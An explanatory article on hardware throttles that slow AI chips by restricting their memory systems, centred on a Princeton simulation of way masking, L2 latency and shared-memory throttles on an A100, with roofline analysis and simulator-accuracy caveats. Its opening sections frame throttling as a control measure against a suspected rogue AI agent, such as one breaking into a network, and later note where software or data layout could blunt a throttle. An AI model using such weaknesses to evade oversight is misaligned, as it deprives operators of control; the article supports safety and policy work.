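# Limiting the speed of AI chips through their memory systems

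## What is a memory throttle, and what part of an AI chip does it act on?

A memory throttle is a circuit that slows a chip by restricting its supply of data. The chips that run large AI models, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), combine many small processors that do arithmetic with a memory system that supplies them with numbers. Even a fast processor sits idle while it waits for numbers. A memory throttle acts on the memory system and leaves the arithmetic circuits unchanged. It shrinks the chip's fast on-chip storage (its cache), lowers the number of bytes that can move along some path each second (the bandwidth), or lengthens the time between a request for data and its arrival (the latency).

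A manufacturer may want to use such a circuit to cap a chip's speed before selling it, either for commercial reasons or to comply with rules such as export controls. The other use is safety. An operator who suspects an AI system of doing harm can shut down the hardware, but that also stops everyone else's work on it, and the suspicion may be wrong. Slowing the system is a milder step. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reported on a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or full shutdown of models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. Throttling in the bill's sense could also be done in software. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide for policymakers, warn that broader interventions tend to cause more collateral damage,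 and suggest looking for the least disruptive one that will halt the incident.

### Static and dynamic limits

A static limit is a cap that the manufacturer fixes when it makes or sells the chip, and it applies to every use of the chip for as long as the chip lasts. Chipmakers routinely impose such limits for business reasons. The full design behind NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU, has 128 cores and six stacks of memory, while the product that NVIDIA (2020) announced has 108 cores and five stacks. US export controls, which cap the performance of chips sold to certain destinations, also rely on static limits.

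A dynamic limit is a cap that someone can switch on, switch off or adjust while the chip runs. A chip with a dynamic limit could run the most capable models at full speed for years, then drop to an eighth of its normal bandwidth when it receives an authorised command. That fraction, 1/8, is called the cut depth.

The first detailed design for throttles of this kind came from Princeton University in July 2026. For *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) worked with Lauren Malek and David Wentzlaff to identify which parts of a GPU's memory system would make good throttles, design the circuits and test them in a simulator. Malek had already developed one of the throttles in an undergraduate thesis, *The AI Kill Switch* (2026).

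Ma and Forzani argue for throttling by pointing to the weaknesses of the alternatives. Training a model to behave well, or filtering its inputs and outputs, leaves its abilities intact, and such measures have repeatedly failed. Limiting the files and commands that an AI agent can reach is stronger, but an agent needs broad permissions to be useful and can misuse them. Shutting down the whole chip stops the agent along with every other job on the chip. Ma and Forzani place throttling between the software safeguards and the shutdown, because hardware enforces it and the operator can adjust its strength. A throttled AI system must either produce work of the same quality more slowly, which leaves time for an investigation, or switch to a smaller and weaker model.

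GPUs already have circuits that lower their clock speed, but these slow nearly everything on the chip. An operator with thousands of chips can also disconnect some and leave the rest running, but a large model spread over several chips will usually stop altogether if it loses one. Throttling gives little protection against harm that takes only a few words of output, such as a command that deletes a database. The case for it is stronger when the harm requires a long series of steps. An agent breaking into a network at a quarter of its usual speed gives the defenders up to four times as long to notice.

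### From main memory to the arithmetic units

The A100 is a convenient example because the Princeton researchers modelled their throttles on it. Its clock ticks up to 1.41 billion times a second. Each tick, called a cycle, lasts about 0.7 nanoseconds and is the shortest step in which anything on the chip can happen. Each of the chip's 108 cores (NVIDIA calls them "streaming multiprocessors") has its own schedulers, arithmetic units and small memory.

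Suppose a core needs one weight, one of the billions of learned numbers that make up a language model. In the common 16-bit format, the weight takes two bytes. It starts out in DRAM, the chip's main memory. In data-centre GPUs this is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit in the same package as the processor. The later version of the A100 has 80 GB of HBM and, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, can read up to 2,039 GB a second from it.

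The core sends its request over the interconnect, the on-chip network that joins the cores to the L2 cache. All the cores share this cache, which holds 40 MB on the A100, and all data from DRAM passes through it. The L2 is divided into sections called banks, which can handle requests at the same time. The Princeton model has 40 banks. If the right bank already holds a copy of the weight, it sends the copy back without using DRAM. Otherwise, it fetches the weight and the data next to it in memory from DRAM, and keeps a copy of the whole block in case a core needs it later.

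That block's address determines which set in the bank can hold it. Each set has a fixed number of places, called ways, and the Princeton model has 16 per set. The block can go into any way in its set. If all 16 are full, the bank must discard an older block from that set to make room, even if there is space elsewhere in the cache. If a core later needs the discarded block, the chip must fetch it from DRAM again.

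From the L2, the weight travels back across the interconnect to the core's shared memory, a fast store of up to 164 KB on the A100 that the threads running on the core share. A thread is a single sequence of instructions, and a core runs many at once. Shared memory is also divided into banks, 32 of them in the Princeton model, and each bank can serve one access per cycle. Threads that need different items from the same bank have to take turns, so NVIDIA advises programmers to avoid these bank conflicts. The threads then copy the weight from shared memory into registers, the tiny stores next to the arithmetic units. From there, it is used by the Tensor Cores, which are units built for multiplying matrices.

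A throttle can sit at almost any point on this route. It can disable some of the L2's ways, so that the cache holds less. It can also delay requests going into the L2 or space out the replies coming back. Inside a core, it can reduce the number of shared-memory banks that respond in the same cycle. A throttle on the L2 affects all 108 cores at once, whereas one on shared memory can slow a single core without slowing the others.

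In one cycle, an A100's DRAM can deliver roughly 1,450 bytes to the whole chip. That is about 13 bytes per core, or fewer than seven 16-bit numbers. In the same cycle, the Tensor Cores in a single core can carry out 2,048 operations. They can stay busy only if each number from DRAM is used in hundreds of calculations, which depends on the workload.

### Prefill and decode

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In prefill, the model reads its whole input at once, so the chip can load a weight and apply it to every token of the input, perhaps thousands of them. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. To produce one token for a single user, the chip has to go through all of the model's weights and use each one only once. In their review, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language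 Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) therefore describe prefill as limited by calculation and decode as limited by memory.

Memory bandwidth strictly limits decode speed, even for a small model. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 16 GB of weights in 16-bit form. At 2 TB a second, an A100 needs 8 milliseconds to read them all for each token, so it cannot generate more than 125 tokens a second for one user, however fast its arithmetic units are. Halving the bandwidth lowers the limit to about 62 tokens a second.

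Companies that serve many users soften this limit by batching conversations, so that one pass through the weights yields a token for each. But the model also keeps a record of each conversation, the key-value cache, and has to reread it for every new token. Because each conversation has its own cache, the part of decode that reads it remains limited by memory however large the batch. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, Patel and Singh put the cache at 1.3 GB for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000, compared with 140 GB for the weights. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Xiaoyu Ma and David Patterson (2026) likewise see memory and the links between chips, rather than arithmetic, as the main obstacles to running language models.

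### The roofline rule

Prefill and decode both spend most of their time on general matrix multiplication, or GEMM. In a language model, one matrix typically holds the M tokens that the chip is processing, with a row of K numbers for each token. The other holds weights and has K rows and N columns. The result has M rows and N columns. M is the length of the input during prefill and the number of conversations in the batch during decode.

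Each of the M × N results takes K multiplications and K additions, so the whole job takes 2MNK operations. The three matrices hold MK, KN and MN numbers of two bytes each. If every matrix crosses between DRAM and the chip exactly once, the number of operations per byte is, as NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* sets out:

arithmetic intensity = 2MNK / 2(MK + KN + MN) = MNK / (MK + KN + MN)

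When M is much smaller than K and N, the intensity of a GEMM is roughly M, the number of tokens that share one pass through the weights. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, recommends this shortcut.

Arithmetic intensity matters because of the roofline rule, which takes its name from the shape of its graph and goes back to Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*. The highest speed that a piece of work can reach is the lower of two ceilings:

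speed = the lower of (peak arithmetic speed) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The A100 can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 2 TB of data a second from DRAM, a ratio of 156 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of workloads that do fewer operations per byte than this, and the arithmetic units limit those that do more.

Ma and Forzani use a weight matrix with K = 4,096 and N = 12,288 to imitate one layer of Mixtral, an open language model. For this matrix, the formula gives about 123 operations per byte with 128 tokens, as in a decode step for 128 conversations, and about 1,755 with 4,096 tokens, as in the prefill of a long document. The table shows the highest speeds that the rule allows, in trillions of operations a second.

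| Tokens (M) | Operations per byte | Speed at 2 TB/s | Speed at 1 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (decode) | 123 | 246 | 123 |
| 4,096 (prefill) | 1,755 | 312 | 312 |

Halving the bandwidth halves the speed of the decode step but does not slow the prefill. The two ceilings then meet at 312 operations per byte instead of 156, which is still far below the prefill's 1,755. Bandwidth would have to fall to about 0.18 TB a second, less than a tenth of normal, before the prefill slowed.

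NVIDIA has made versions of the A100 with different memory speeds but the same listed peak of 312 trillion operations a second. The first version, with 40 GB of memory, reads 1,555 GB a second, and the fastest 80 GB version reads 2,039 GB a second. By the roofline rule, the decode step in the table could run 31% faster on the 80 GB chip, while the prefill would gain nothing.

The rule is a first approximation, and its two main simplifications matter for the design of throttles. The first is that each matrix moves only once. The weight matrix in the example takes up about 100 MB, two and a half times the capacity of the A100's L2 cache. The chip cannot hold all of it there, so the software cuts the result into tiles and has each core work on one tile at a time. A tile of 128 by 128 numbers allows only 64 operations per byte if all of its inputs come from DRAM. At 2 TB a second, that would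 limit even the large prefill multiplication to 128 trillion operations a second, 41% of the chip's peak. The chip does much better in practice because neighbouring tiles need many of the same numbers, and the L2 keeps copies of them. Prefill can therefore withstand a moderate cut in DRAM bandwidth only if the cache holds enough of these shared numbers. If the cache is made small enough, DRAM bandwidth can limit prefill even when that bandwidth is unchanged.

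The formula also simplifies by leaving out latency. GPUs normally hide the wait for data by switching to other threads that already have what they need, which works only when there are enough such threads. NVIDIA gives the example of a single thread that reads 16 bytes and performs 16,000 operations on them. At 1,000 operations per byte, arithmetic should limit its speed, yet a GPU that runs this thread alone leaves nearly all of its circuits idle. The effect of added delay depends on how much other work each core has ready while it waits.

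## Which memory limits slow language models most?

Ma and Forzani worsened ten settings of a simulated A100, one at a time, and timed two typical language-model calculations, prefill and decode. The two differed most in their response to changes in the L2 cache. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size reduced prefill speed by 80% and decode speed by only 3%. Making it eight times slower to respond reduced prefill speed by 3% and decode speed by 80%. The roofline rule could not have predicted either result, because it leaves out latency and counts each matrix as crossing from DRAM only once.

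### The experiment

*Accel-Sim* (Khairy, Shen and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulator that models a GPU cycle by cycle. In its more accurate mode, the simulator starts from a trace, a recording of the instructions and memory addresses that a program produced on a real GPU. It then calculates how long those instructions would take on the modeled chip. The user can give that chip a smaller cache or slower memory than any real GPU has.

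Ma and Forzani set up the model as an A100 and ran two kernels on it. A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU, and a single matrix multiplication is usually one kernel. These two are the multiplications from the roofline table, with Mixtral-sized weights and either 128 tokens (decode) or 4,096 (prefill). To choose them, Ma and Forzani measured how heavily the multiplications in three language models load the Tensor Cores, L2 and DRAM of a real A100. The results fell into two clusters, one for decode and one for prefill, and they took one kernel from each.

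The code comes from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of fast matrix routines. It uses the Stream-K version, which loads the next piece of data while calculating with the current one and splits tiles where necessary to give every core a similar amount of work. Each tile covers 128 by 128 results.

Sizes, bandwidths and clock speeds went down in steps to 1/8 of normal, and latencies went up to 8 times normal. Speed is the inverse of running time, so a kernel that loses 80% of its speed takes five times as long. For comparison, a kernel that depended entirely on one bandwidth would lose 87.5% of its speed when that bandwidth fell to 1/8 of normal. The table shows the speed loss at the most severe setting.

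| Setting | What the cut does | Prefill loss | Decode loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 ways | Leaves fewer places in each set of the cache | 80% | 3% |
| L2 sets | Leaves fewer sets in the cache | 71% | 1% |
| L2 latency | Delays each request to the L2 | 3% | 80% |
| L2 response rate | Spaces out the L2's replies | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory ports | Lets fewer banks respond in one cycle | 63% | 17% |
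| DRAM bus width | Moves fewer bits from DRAM at a time | 34% | 51% |
| DRAM latency | Delays each reply from DRAM | 12% | 36% |
| Interconnect clock | Slows all traffic between the cores and the L2 | 87% | 59% |
| L2 clock | Slows the L2's own circuits | 70% | 30% |
| DRAM clock | Slows the main memory | 60% | 68% |

The study's table gives decode's loss from DRAM latency as 36%, the figure used here, but its text gives 30%. The kernel takes 56% longer with a 36% loss and 43% longer with a 30% loss. With either figure, extra delay in DRAM hurts decode much less than extra delay in the L2.

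### Why prefill needs the cache

Most of the difference between the phases comes from the tiles. With 4,096 tokens, the result matrix splits into 3,072 tiles, in 32 rows and 96 columns. The chip uses each block of weights for 32 tiles and each block of token data for 96. A 40 MB cache can serve many of these repeated reads. With only two of its 16 ways, the cache holds 5 MB and discards blocks that other cores are about to request, so the chip has to fetch them from DRAM again.

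With 128 tokens there is a single row of 96 tiles, and only one tile uses each block of weights, so a cached copy of that block is useless once the tile is finished. All 96 tiles share the token data, but this is only about 1 MB and fits easily in what remains of the cache. The smaller cache therefore barely slows decode.

Lost reuse alone can't explain the prefill kernel's 80% loss. Even with no reuse in the L2, the roofline rule would allow 41% of the chip's peak speed with a memory bandwidth of 2 TB a second, and 32% with the first A100's 1,555 GB a second. The rest of the loss probably comes from cores waiting for data. In the simulation, the average time to fetch data from memory rose as the cache shrank, and the cores stalled more often.

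Prefill makes very heavy use of the route from the cache to the arithmetic units, which is limited by the L2 response rate and the shared-memory ports. Each tile needs about 2 MB of inputs, so the 3,072 tiles read about 6.4 GB from the L2, although the two input matrices hold only 134 MB. All of that data passes through shared memory on its way to the Tensor Cores. Cutting either the L2 response rate or the shared-memory port capacity to an eighth makes it the bottleneck, and prefill loses roughly two thirds of its speed. Decode loses less than a fifth because its kernel already spends much of its time waiting for data and has spare capacity on both.

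Slowing the interconnect's clock affects the same traffic, and the 87% loss is almost exactly what one would expect if prefill depended only on the interconnect.

Cuts to DRAM bandwidth slow prefill less. By the roofline rule, cutting bandwidth to 1/8 should not slow it at all, but in the simulation the kernel lost 34% of its speed because even a full-sized L2 cannot hold all the data the tiles share. Slowing the DRAM's clock reduced the kernel's speed by 60%. A slower clock lowers bandwidth and also lengthens every step of each access, which may be why it slows the kernel more than a narrower bus does.

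### Why decode is sensitive to delay

Ma and Forzani explain the effect of L2 latency in terms of arithmetic intensity. Prefill has enough arithmetic ready to hide the added delay, but decode has too little, so decode takes longer.

From their numbers, we can also estimate that the decode kernel spent about 57% of its time waiting on the L2 cache before it was throttled. Its running time grew roughly linearly with L2 latency, reaching five times the original when the latency reached eight times its normal value. The added latency, seven times the normal amount, thus added four times the original running time, so the normal latency must account for about 4/7 of the original time.

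The result for the DRAM bus supports the same conclusion. Cutting bandwidth to an eighth of normal only doubled the kernel's running time. Moving the same data must take at least eight times as long at that bandwidth, so the unthrottled kernel was using at most about 26% of the DRAM bandwidth. This kernel was limited mainly by memory delay, although decode is usually described as limited by memory bandwidth.

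A kernel that requested its data further in advance would respond differently. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) assumes that decode can do this almost perfectly, because a language model reads its weights in a regular order that is known in advance. The paper, from NVIDIA Research, uses a mathematical model to estimate the highest speed that a given set of chips could reach. For batches of 32 conversations, it calculates 42 operations per byte for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 90 for DeepSeek-V3, another open model. Both figures are well below the A100's ratio of 156, so bandwidth limits the speed and memory latency does not affect the result. On those assumptions, cutting DRAM bandwidth to an eighth would reduce decode speed by close to 87.5%, and a slower L2 would not reduce it at all.

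Measurements on real GPUs fall between these two pictures. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed decode for a single user on four NVIDIA GPUs, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and conversations of 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Chen compared each time with the minimum the GPU's bandwidth would allow. The A100 reached between 19% and 42% of its bandwidth-limited speed, with a median of about 27%. The faster H100 had a median of 26%, and the much slower L4 reached 69%.

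Real decode on an A100 can therefore leave most of the DRAM bandwidth idle, as the simulated kernel did. The resemblance is partly a coincidence, because some of the time Chen measured goes to the processor that sends kernels to the GPU one by one. When Chen submitted the whole sequence at once, the H100 ran 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster. The Princeton simulation has no such overhead because it times a single kernel. It also processes 128 tokens, while Chen's tests processed one. Chen's results make it more likely that a moderate cut in DRAM bandwidth would slow decode less than the roofline rule predicts, but they do not establish that the L2's delay limits the speed of real decode.

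The simulated effect of slowing the L2 clock is another reason for caution. If a real L2 ran at an eighth of its clock speed, its circuits would take about eight times as long to handle a request, which should slow decode badly. In the simulation, decode lost only 30% of its speed, compared with 80% when L2 latency was increased eightfold. The most likely explanation is that the simulator stores most of the L2's delay as a separate setting, which doesn't change with the clock. If so, the 80% loss comes from delaying the entire trip through the L2, and a throttle would have to impose the same delay.

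### Choosing four throttles

Ma and Forzani wanted throttles that reach a given slowdown with a small cut, that slow the chip steadily as the cut deepens, and that affect one phase much more than the other. They kept four: L2 ways, L2 latency, the L2 response rate and the shared-memory ports.

Lowering clock speeds did not selectively slow one phase. Cutting the interconnect clock limited prefill more than any other method, but it also slowed decode by 59%. Ma and Forzani still consider clock cuts useful as a crude limit. Throttling the DRAM settings has moderate effects on both phases and puts more strain on the rest of the memory system.

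Removing L2 sets shrinks the cache, as removing ways does, and it slowed prefill nearly as much. But at some settings the kernel ran slower than it did with even fewer sets, because the rule for assigning addresses to sets changes with the number of sets.

A simple example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a cache has eight sets and assigns each block to the set given by the remainder when its address is divided by eight. Blocks 0, 6, 12 and 18 go to sets 0, 6, 4 and 2, so they don't compete for space. With six sets, the remainders are all 0, and the four blocks compete for one set. With four sets, the remainders are 0, 2, 0 and 2, so the blocks spread over two sets and the smaller cache works better. Real GPUs use more complex mappings from addresses to sets, but the simulated A100 had the same problem at certain set counts. Removing ways instead of sets avoids the problem because each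 block stays in the same set.

Three of the four throttles in the final selection act on prefill, and L2 latency is the only one that slows decode by more than a fifth. If better software could hide the added L2 latency, an operator would need another way to slow decode. Of the settings that Ma and Forzani tested, limiting the DRAM bus would be the obvious substitute, since it reduced decode speed by 51%. It would also become more effective in that case, because a kernel that no longer waits for the L2 will use more of the DRAM's bandwidth.

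### Other models, longer conversations and larger batches

To test whether the results from two matrix multiplications carry over to full language models, Ma and Forzani simulated the five kernels that take up most of the time in each layer of a model. Four are matrix multiplications, and the fifth is attention, which compares each token with the earlier ones and reads the key-value cache during decode. They gave the kernels the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B, then added up the running times. They simulated prefill with one input of 4,096 tokens, and decode with 128 conversations of varying lengths, averaging 2,048 tokens.

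The totals followed the same pattern as the two test kernels, and within each phase all the matrix multiplications responded almost identically. The totals are estimates of a model's running time, because Ma and Forzani did not run a complete model through the simulator. For the longest prefill kernels, they simulated the first 2 billion instructions and scaled up the result, which they found accurate to within 5%. CUTLASS had no kernel for the unusual form of attention in DeepSeek-V3, so they estimated its running time from the amount of data it moves.

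The sums also leave out the smaller operations between the main kernels and all communication between chips. Llama 3's 140 GB of weights do not fit on one 80 GB A100, so several chips would have to share each layer or divide the layers among them. Time spent passing results between chips would reduce the effect of a memory throttle. Mixtral sends each token to two of eight alternative sets of weights, called experts, so a batch of 128 tokens gives each expert only 32 on average. The sums include no separate kernels for these smaller multiplications.

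Attention was the one real exception to the pattern. During decode, it was far less sensitive to L2 latency than the matrix multiplications were. DRAM bandwidth limits its speed instead, because each conversation has its own key-value cache. The exception had little effect on the totals because attention took up only a small part of the running time.

That part grows as conversations get longer. Ma and Forzani found that decode attention time rises in proportion to the length of the key-value cache. By Patel and Singh's figures, the caches of four 128,000-token conversations together take up more memory than Llama 3's weights. An AI agent working on a long task can accumulate a context that long. Extra L2 latency would probably slow such an agent less than the experiment suggests, and a cut in DRAM bandwidth would probably slow it more.

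During prefill, attention responded to the throttles much as the matrix multiplications did, but a newer simulation casts some doubt on how far this holds for the cache. In *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era*, Pan, An and colleagues (2026) studied the H100, whose L2 has two halves that keep duplicate copies of some data. This layout caused 20% more L2 misses in a prefill attention kernel than a hypothetical undivided cache, but did not slow the kernel measurably. However, the loss of space was much milder than a cut to 1/8, and the missing data was often in the other half of the L2. Reads from DRAM rose by only 2%. The result suggests that prefill can tolerate a somewhat smaller cache, and is compatible with a steep loss at the deepest cuts. Ma and Forzani describe the effect of removing ways as having a threshold. The two simulations agree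 on decode, where Pan and colleagues found virtually no reuse of data in the L2.

The last check varied M, the number of tokens that share one pass through the weights. Ma and Forzani ran the Mixtral-sized multiplication with M from 128 to 4,096 and applied each throttle at its deepest setting. L2 latency had the strongest effect when M was small. Its effect faded as M grew, and somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens, the three prefill throttles began to have a stronger effect.

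By the roofline rule, this multiplication should stop depending on DRAM bandwidth at about 164 tokens. The actual changeover comes later, which fits the idea that delay was the decode kernel's main problem. At 128 tokens, there are fewer tiles than cores, so a waiting core has no other tile to work on. At 1,024 tokens, each core has about seven tiles.

The changeover complicates throttling. Companies that run language models often combine the prefill of one user's input with the decode of other users' answers, and the number of tokens in a batch can change from moment to moment. Slowing only the L2's responses might have little effect on a server with large batches. The sweep also goes no lower than 128 tokens, so it does not cover a model that serves one user or a handful, which is how someone might run a stolen copy.

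### How far to trust the simulator

Khairy and colleagues compared Accel-Sim with real GPUs from four generations. On the V100, NVIDIA's main data-centre GPU before the A100, its predicted running times were off by 15% on average across 80 programs. The average error for CUTLASS matrix multiplications on the Tensor Cores was 12%. Two of these multiplications had shapes close to the Princeton kernels, and the predicted time was off by 14% for the one with 128 columns and by 4% for the one with 7,000. The average error was higher, at 33%, on a set of 60 machine-learning programs. The simulated bandwidth of the L2, on which three of the four chosen throttles act, was within 22% of the real figure, while DRAM bandwidth was almost exact.

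*Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* (2025) reports tests of Accel-Sim on four consumer and workstation cards from the A100's generation, using 143 benchmarks. The average errors were 28% to 32%, and the worst was 543%. None of the cards was an A100, and their L2 caches are only 5 or 6 MB, so the errors may not carry over to an A100. Pan and colleagues make the most direct comparison, but for Accel-Sim 2.0, a rebuilt simulator they released a month after the Princeton study. Its average error on a real A100 is 15%, and about 18% for language models such as Llama 3.1 and Mixtral. They also point out that the A100's L2 has two partitions, each with its own share of the DRAM. The original Accel-Sim treats the cache as a single unit.

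Errors of this size would not erase the largest differences. If the simulator made the normal running time 30% too short and the slowed one 30% too long, a simulated fivefold slowdown would really be 2.7-fold, which is still a loss of 63%. The same errors would exceed smaller differences, so losses of 66% and 63% do not show that capping the L2's response rate works better than closing shared-memory ports.

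The published errors also apply only to chips as NVIDIA built them. An error that affects the normal and throttled runs equally cancels out when one is divided by the other, but a mistake in how the simulator handles a nearly closed cache or a very slow L2 does not. No A100 has these throttles, so the most extreme settings can't be checked against real hardware. The closest available test would be to lower a real A100's clock speeds and see whether prefill and decode slow down as the simulator predicts.

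The experiment covers inference, the running of a finished model, on a chip that NVIDIA announced in 2020. Like prefill, training relies on multiplications with thousands of tokens at a time, so the throttles that slow prefill might well slow training too, but Ma and Forzani did not simulate training.

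## How can a chip's cache be shrunk while it runs?

The prefill kernel lost 80% of its speed on a simulated chip whose L2 cache had only two ways per set from the start. A throttle has to impose the same limit on a chip with 16 ways per set during a calculation, and be able to lift it afterward. Ma and Forzani do this with way masking, which stops the cache from putting new data in some of its ways. Server processors have used way masking for about a decade to divide a cache between programs.

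### Masking one set

When a request reaches an L2 bank, the bank uses one part of the block's address, the index, to find the right set. It then compares another part, the tag, with the tags of all 16 blocks in that set. If one matches, the request is a hit. Otherwise it is a miss, and the bank has to discard an older block to make room for the new one.

Ideally, the bank would discard the block that the cores used least recently. Tracking the exact order of use for 16 blocks takes a lot of circuitry, so chips use an approximation called pseudo-LRU ("least recently used"). One common version gives each set a tree of 15 bits. Each bit points to whichever half of its branch the cores used less recently, and the bank follows the pointers down to a single way.

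Way masking changes only this choice. Each bank stores one 16-bit mask for every throttle level, with one bit per way. With eight levels, the masks can leave 16, 14, 12, and so on down to 2 ways open. The trigger sets a level number, and a selector passes the mask for that level to the replacement circuit. The circuit may choose only among the open ways.

Suppose a set holds blocks A to P in ways 0 to 15, that A is the least recently used and B the next, and that the throttle has just closed every way except 0 and 1. The cores then make six requests:

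| Request | Result | Blocks in ways 0 and 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| K | Hit in way 10 | A, B |
| Q | Miss, Q replaces A | Q, B |
| R | Miss, R replaces B | Q, R |
| S | Miss, S replaces Q | S, R |
| Q | Miss, Q replaces R | S, Q |
| K | Hit in way 10 | S, Q |

With all 16 ways open, the second request for Q would have been a hit. Here the cores are cycling through three new blocks with room for only two, so each miss after the first two discards the block they need next. If they were cycling through two new blocks, both would stay in the cache, and removing ways would cause no more misses once both were loaded. This may be why speed holds up as ways are removed until the shared data no longer fits in the open ways, then drops quickly. Real programs request data in a less regular order, which makes the drop more gradual.

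### Old data stays readable

Block K is still available in the example because the bank keeps comparing all 16 tags. Ma and Forzani chose this for simplicity. Some old blocks may contain results that the cores have not yet saved to DRAM, so emptying the closed ways would require copying those results out first, which takes extra circuits. Leaving the blocks in place avoids this, and the mask can change in a single cycle.

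The drawback is that the slowdown is gradual. In the simulation, prefill took about 80,000 cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond, to settle at its new speed.

The slowdown may also be weaker than the 80% figure suggests. As Ma and Forzani describe the design, ordinary replacement never removes an old block from a closed way, because the replacement circuit can no longer choose that way. The block stays useful as long as programs keep requesting its address. Language-model software often reuses addresses, because the weights stay in one place and successive layers can share the same buffers for intermediate results. Up to 35 MB of old data could therefore keep producing hits.

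This explanation fits the runs in which Ma and Forzani switched the throttles on partway through a kernel. After the deepest cut, the chip completed about 1,600 instructions per cycle with way masking and about 1,000 with the shared-memory throttle. Yet when the smaller resources were in place from the start, removing ways caused the larger loss, 80% compared with 63% for reducing shared memory. If 1,000 instructions per cycle corresponds to a 63% loss, 1,600 corresponds to a loss of only about 41%. This estimate is rough because the instruction rate fluctuated widely under way masking.

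If old data does weaken the throttle, the chip could empty the closed ways once, when the throttle comes on. Even if all 35 MB were unsaved results, writing them to DRAM at 2 TB a second would take less than 20 microseconds, about a third of the time prefill took to settle without this step.

### The cost of the masks, and of removing sets instead

Ma and Forzani measure the added hardware in flip-flops, circuits that store one bit each. For the simulated A100, the masks need:

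16 ways × 8 levels × 40 banks = 5,120 flip-flops

The formula includes all eight levels, although the paper describes the result as "per level". A single level needs 640 bits. The L2 stores about 336 million bits of data, roughly 65,000 times as many as the masks for all eight levels.

The total leaves out the selectors and the changes to the replacement circuit, which are logic rather than storage. But it assumes that the masks are stored in flip-flops, which take more space than read-only memory. The masks never need to change, so a manufacturer could put them in read-only memory, which would also prevent anyone from rewriting them later.

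Removing sets would be harder. Suppose a block is 128 bytes. Each 1 MB bank then has 512 sets, and the index needs nine bits. With only 64 sets, the index needs six bits, and the other three have to move into the tag. Blocks that used to go to eight different sets now share one, so without the extra tag bits the bank could return data from the wrong block. Adding three bits to every tag in the remaining sets takes 40 × 64 × 16 × 3 = 122,880 bits, 24 times as many as the way masks.

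The chip would also have to empty or rearrange the cache each time the level changed, because some blocks would be in sets where the bank no longer looked for them. Closing ways leaves the index and tags unchanged and avoids the erratic speeds that cutting sets caused in the simulation.

Software can divide a cache by sets without any change to its circuits. In this method, called page colouring, the operating system chooses each program's memory addresses so that its data goes only to certain sets. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) compares page colouring with way partitioning on two boards with Arm processors. Both methods protected programs from interference from other programs, and neither was always better, but way partitioning looked more suitable for most real uses because colouring is complicated to implement. Colouring would also be a poor basis for a throttle because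 it works only if the operating system carries it out.

### Intel's Cache Allocation Technology

The Princeton design is modelled on Cache Allocation Technology (CAT), which Intel developed for servers that run many programs at once. The programs share a large cache first-come, first-served, so a background job such as video conversion can fill it and slow down more important programs. Intel (2016) calls such a job a "noisy neighbor" and offers CAT as a way to contain it.

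The operating system, or the hypervisor that manages virtual machines, assigns each program to a class of service. Each class has its own mask in a processor register, and masks can overlap to let two classes share some ways. As in the Princeton design, a mask restricts where new data can go. Intel (2025) defines it as a limit on the cache space that a class "may fill".

On Linux, an administrator changes a mask by writing a number to a file. The Linux kernel documentation, *User Interface for Resource Control feature (resctrl)* (2016), gives an example of a 20-bit mask in which each bit stands for 5% of the cache. A program moved to a smaller share can still use the data it already has in the cache. On a busy server this data soon disappears, because other classes can still fill the ways the program has lost.

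Linux can also preserve old data deliberately, through a procedure called pseudo-locking. It loads chosen data into part of the cache and then closes that part to new data from every program. The chosen data usually stays there and keeps producing hits. A GPU throttle that closes the same ways to all programs would unintentionally create the same conditions, so old data in those ways could also keep producing hits.

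Intel's own tests show large benefits from protecting a program's share of the cache (Intel, 2016). A web server competing with other programs for cache ran over 27% faster when Cache Allocation Technology (CAT) gave it more. In another test, competing programs cut the speed of a network program from about 12 million packets a second to 4 million, and CAT restored it.

Independent tests gave more mixed results. Sohal, Bechtel and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Intel Resource Director Technology (RDT)*, reserved six ways for one core on each of two Intel processors while other cores wrote heavily to memory. Without CAT, the protected core's program could get 80% of its data from main memory. On the newer processor, Ice Lake, CAT kept the miss rate constant however many other cores were active. The rate varied with the amount of data the program used, from almost zero for small amounts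 to about 20% when the data was as large as the reserved space.

On the older processor, Cascade Lake, CAT worked until about 11 other cores were active. Beyond that point, misses rose almost as sharply as they had without CAT. A GPU throttle could have similar faults, so its designers would need to test it under the heaviest traffic the chip can produce. Prefill, the main target of a smaller cache, puts this kind of load on the L2.

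Software also affected how much cache a program needed. Sohal and colleagues suspected that many of the remaining misses came from blocks competing for the same sets, since a program with fewer ways has less room in each set. They increased the operating system's memory page size from 4 KB to 1 GB, which spread the data more evenly across the sets. On Ice Lake, the 20% miss rate fell to 0.1%. A throttled program might recover some speed by rearranging its data, but not much if the data it needed was several times larger than the open part of the cache.

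### NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can already divide their caches. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with the A100 and still offers on its Rubin chips, splits one GPU into as many as seven instances for different users. According to NVIDIA, each instance has its own L2 cache banks, memory controllers and paths through the interconnect, so one user's work cannot crowd out another's data.

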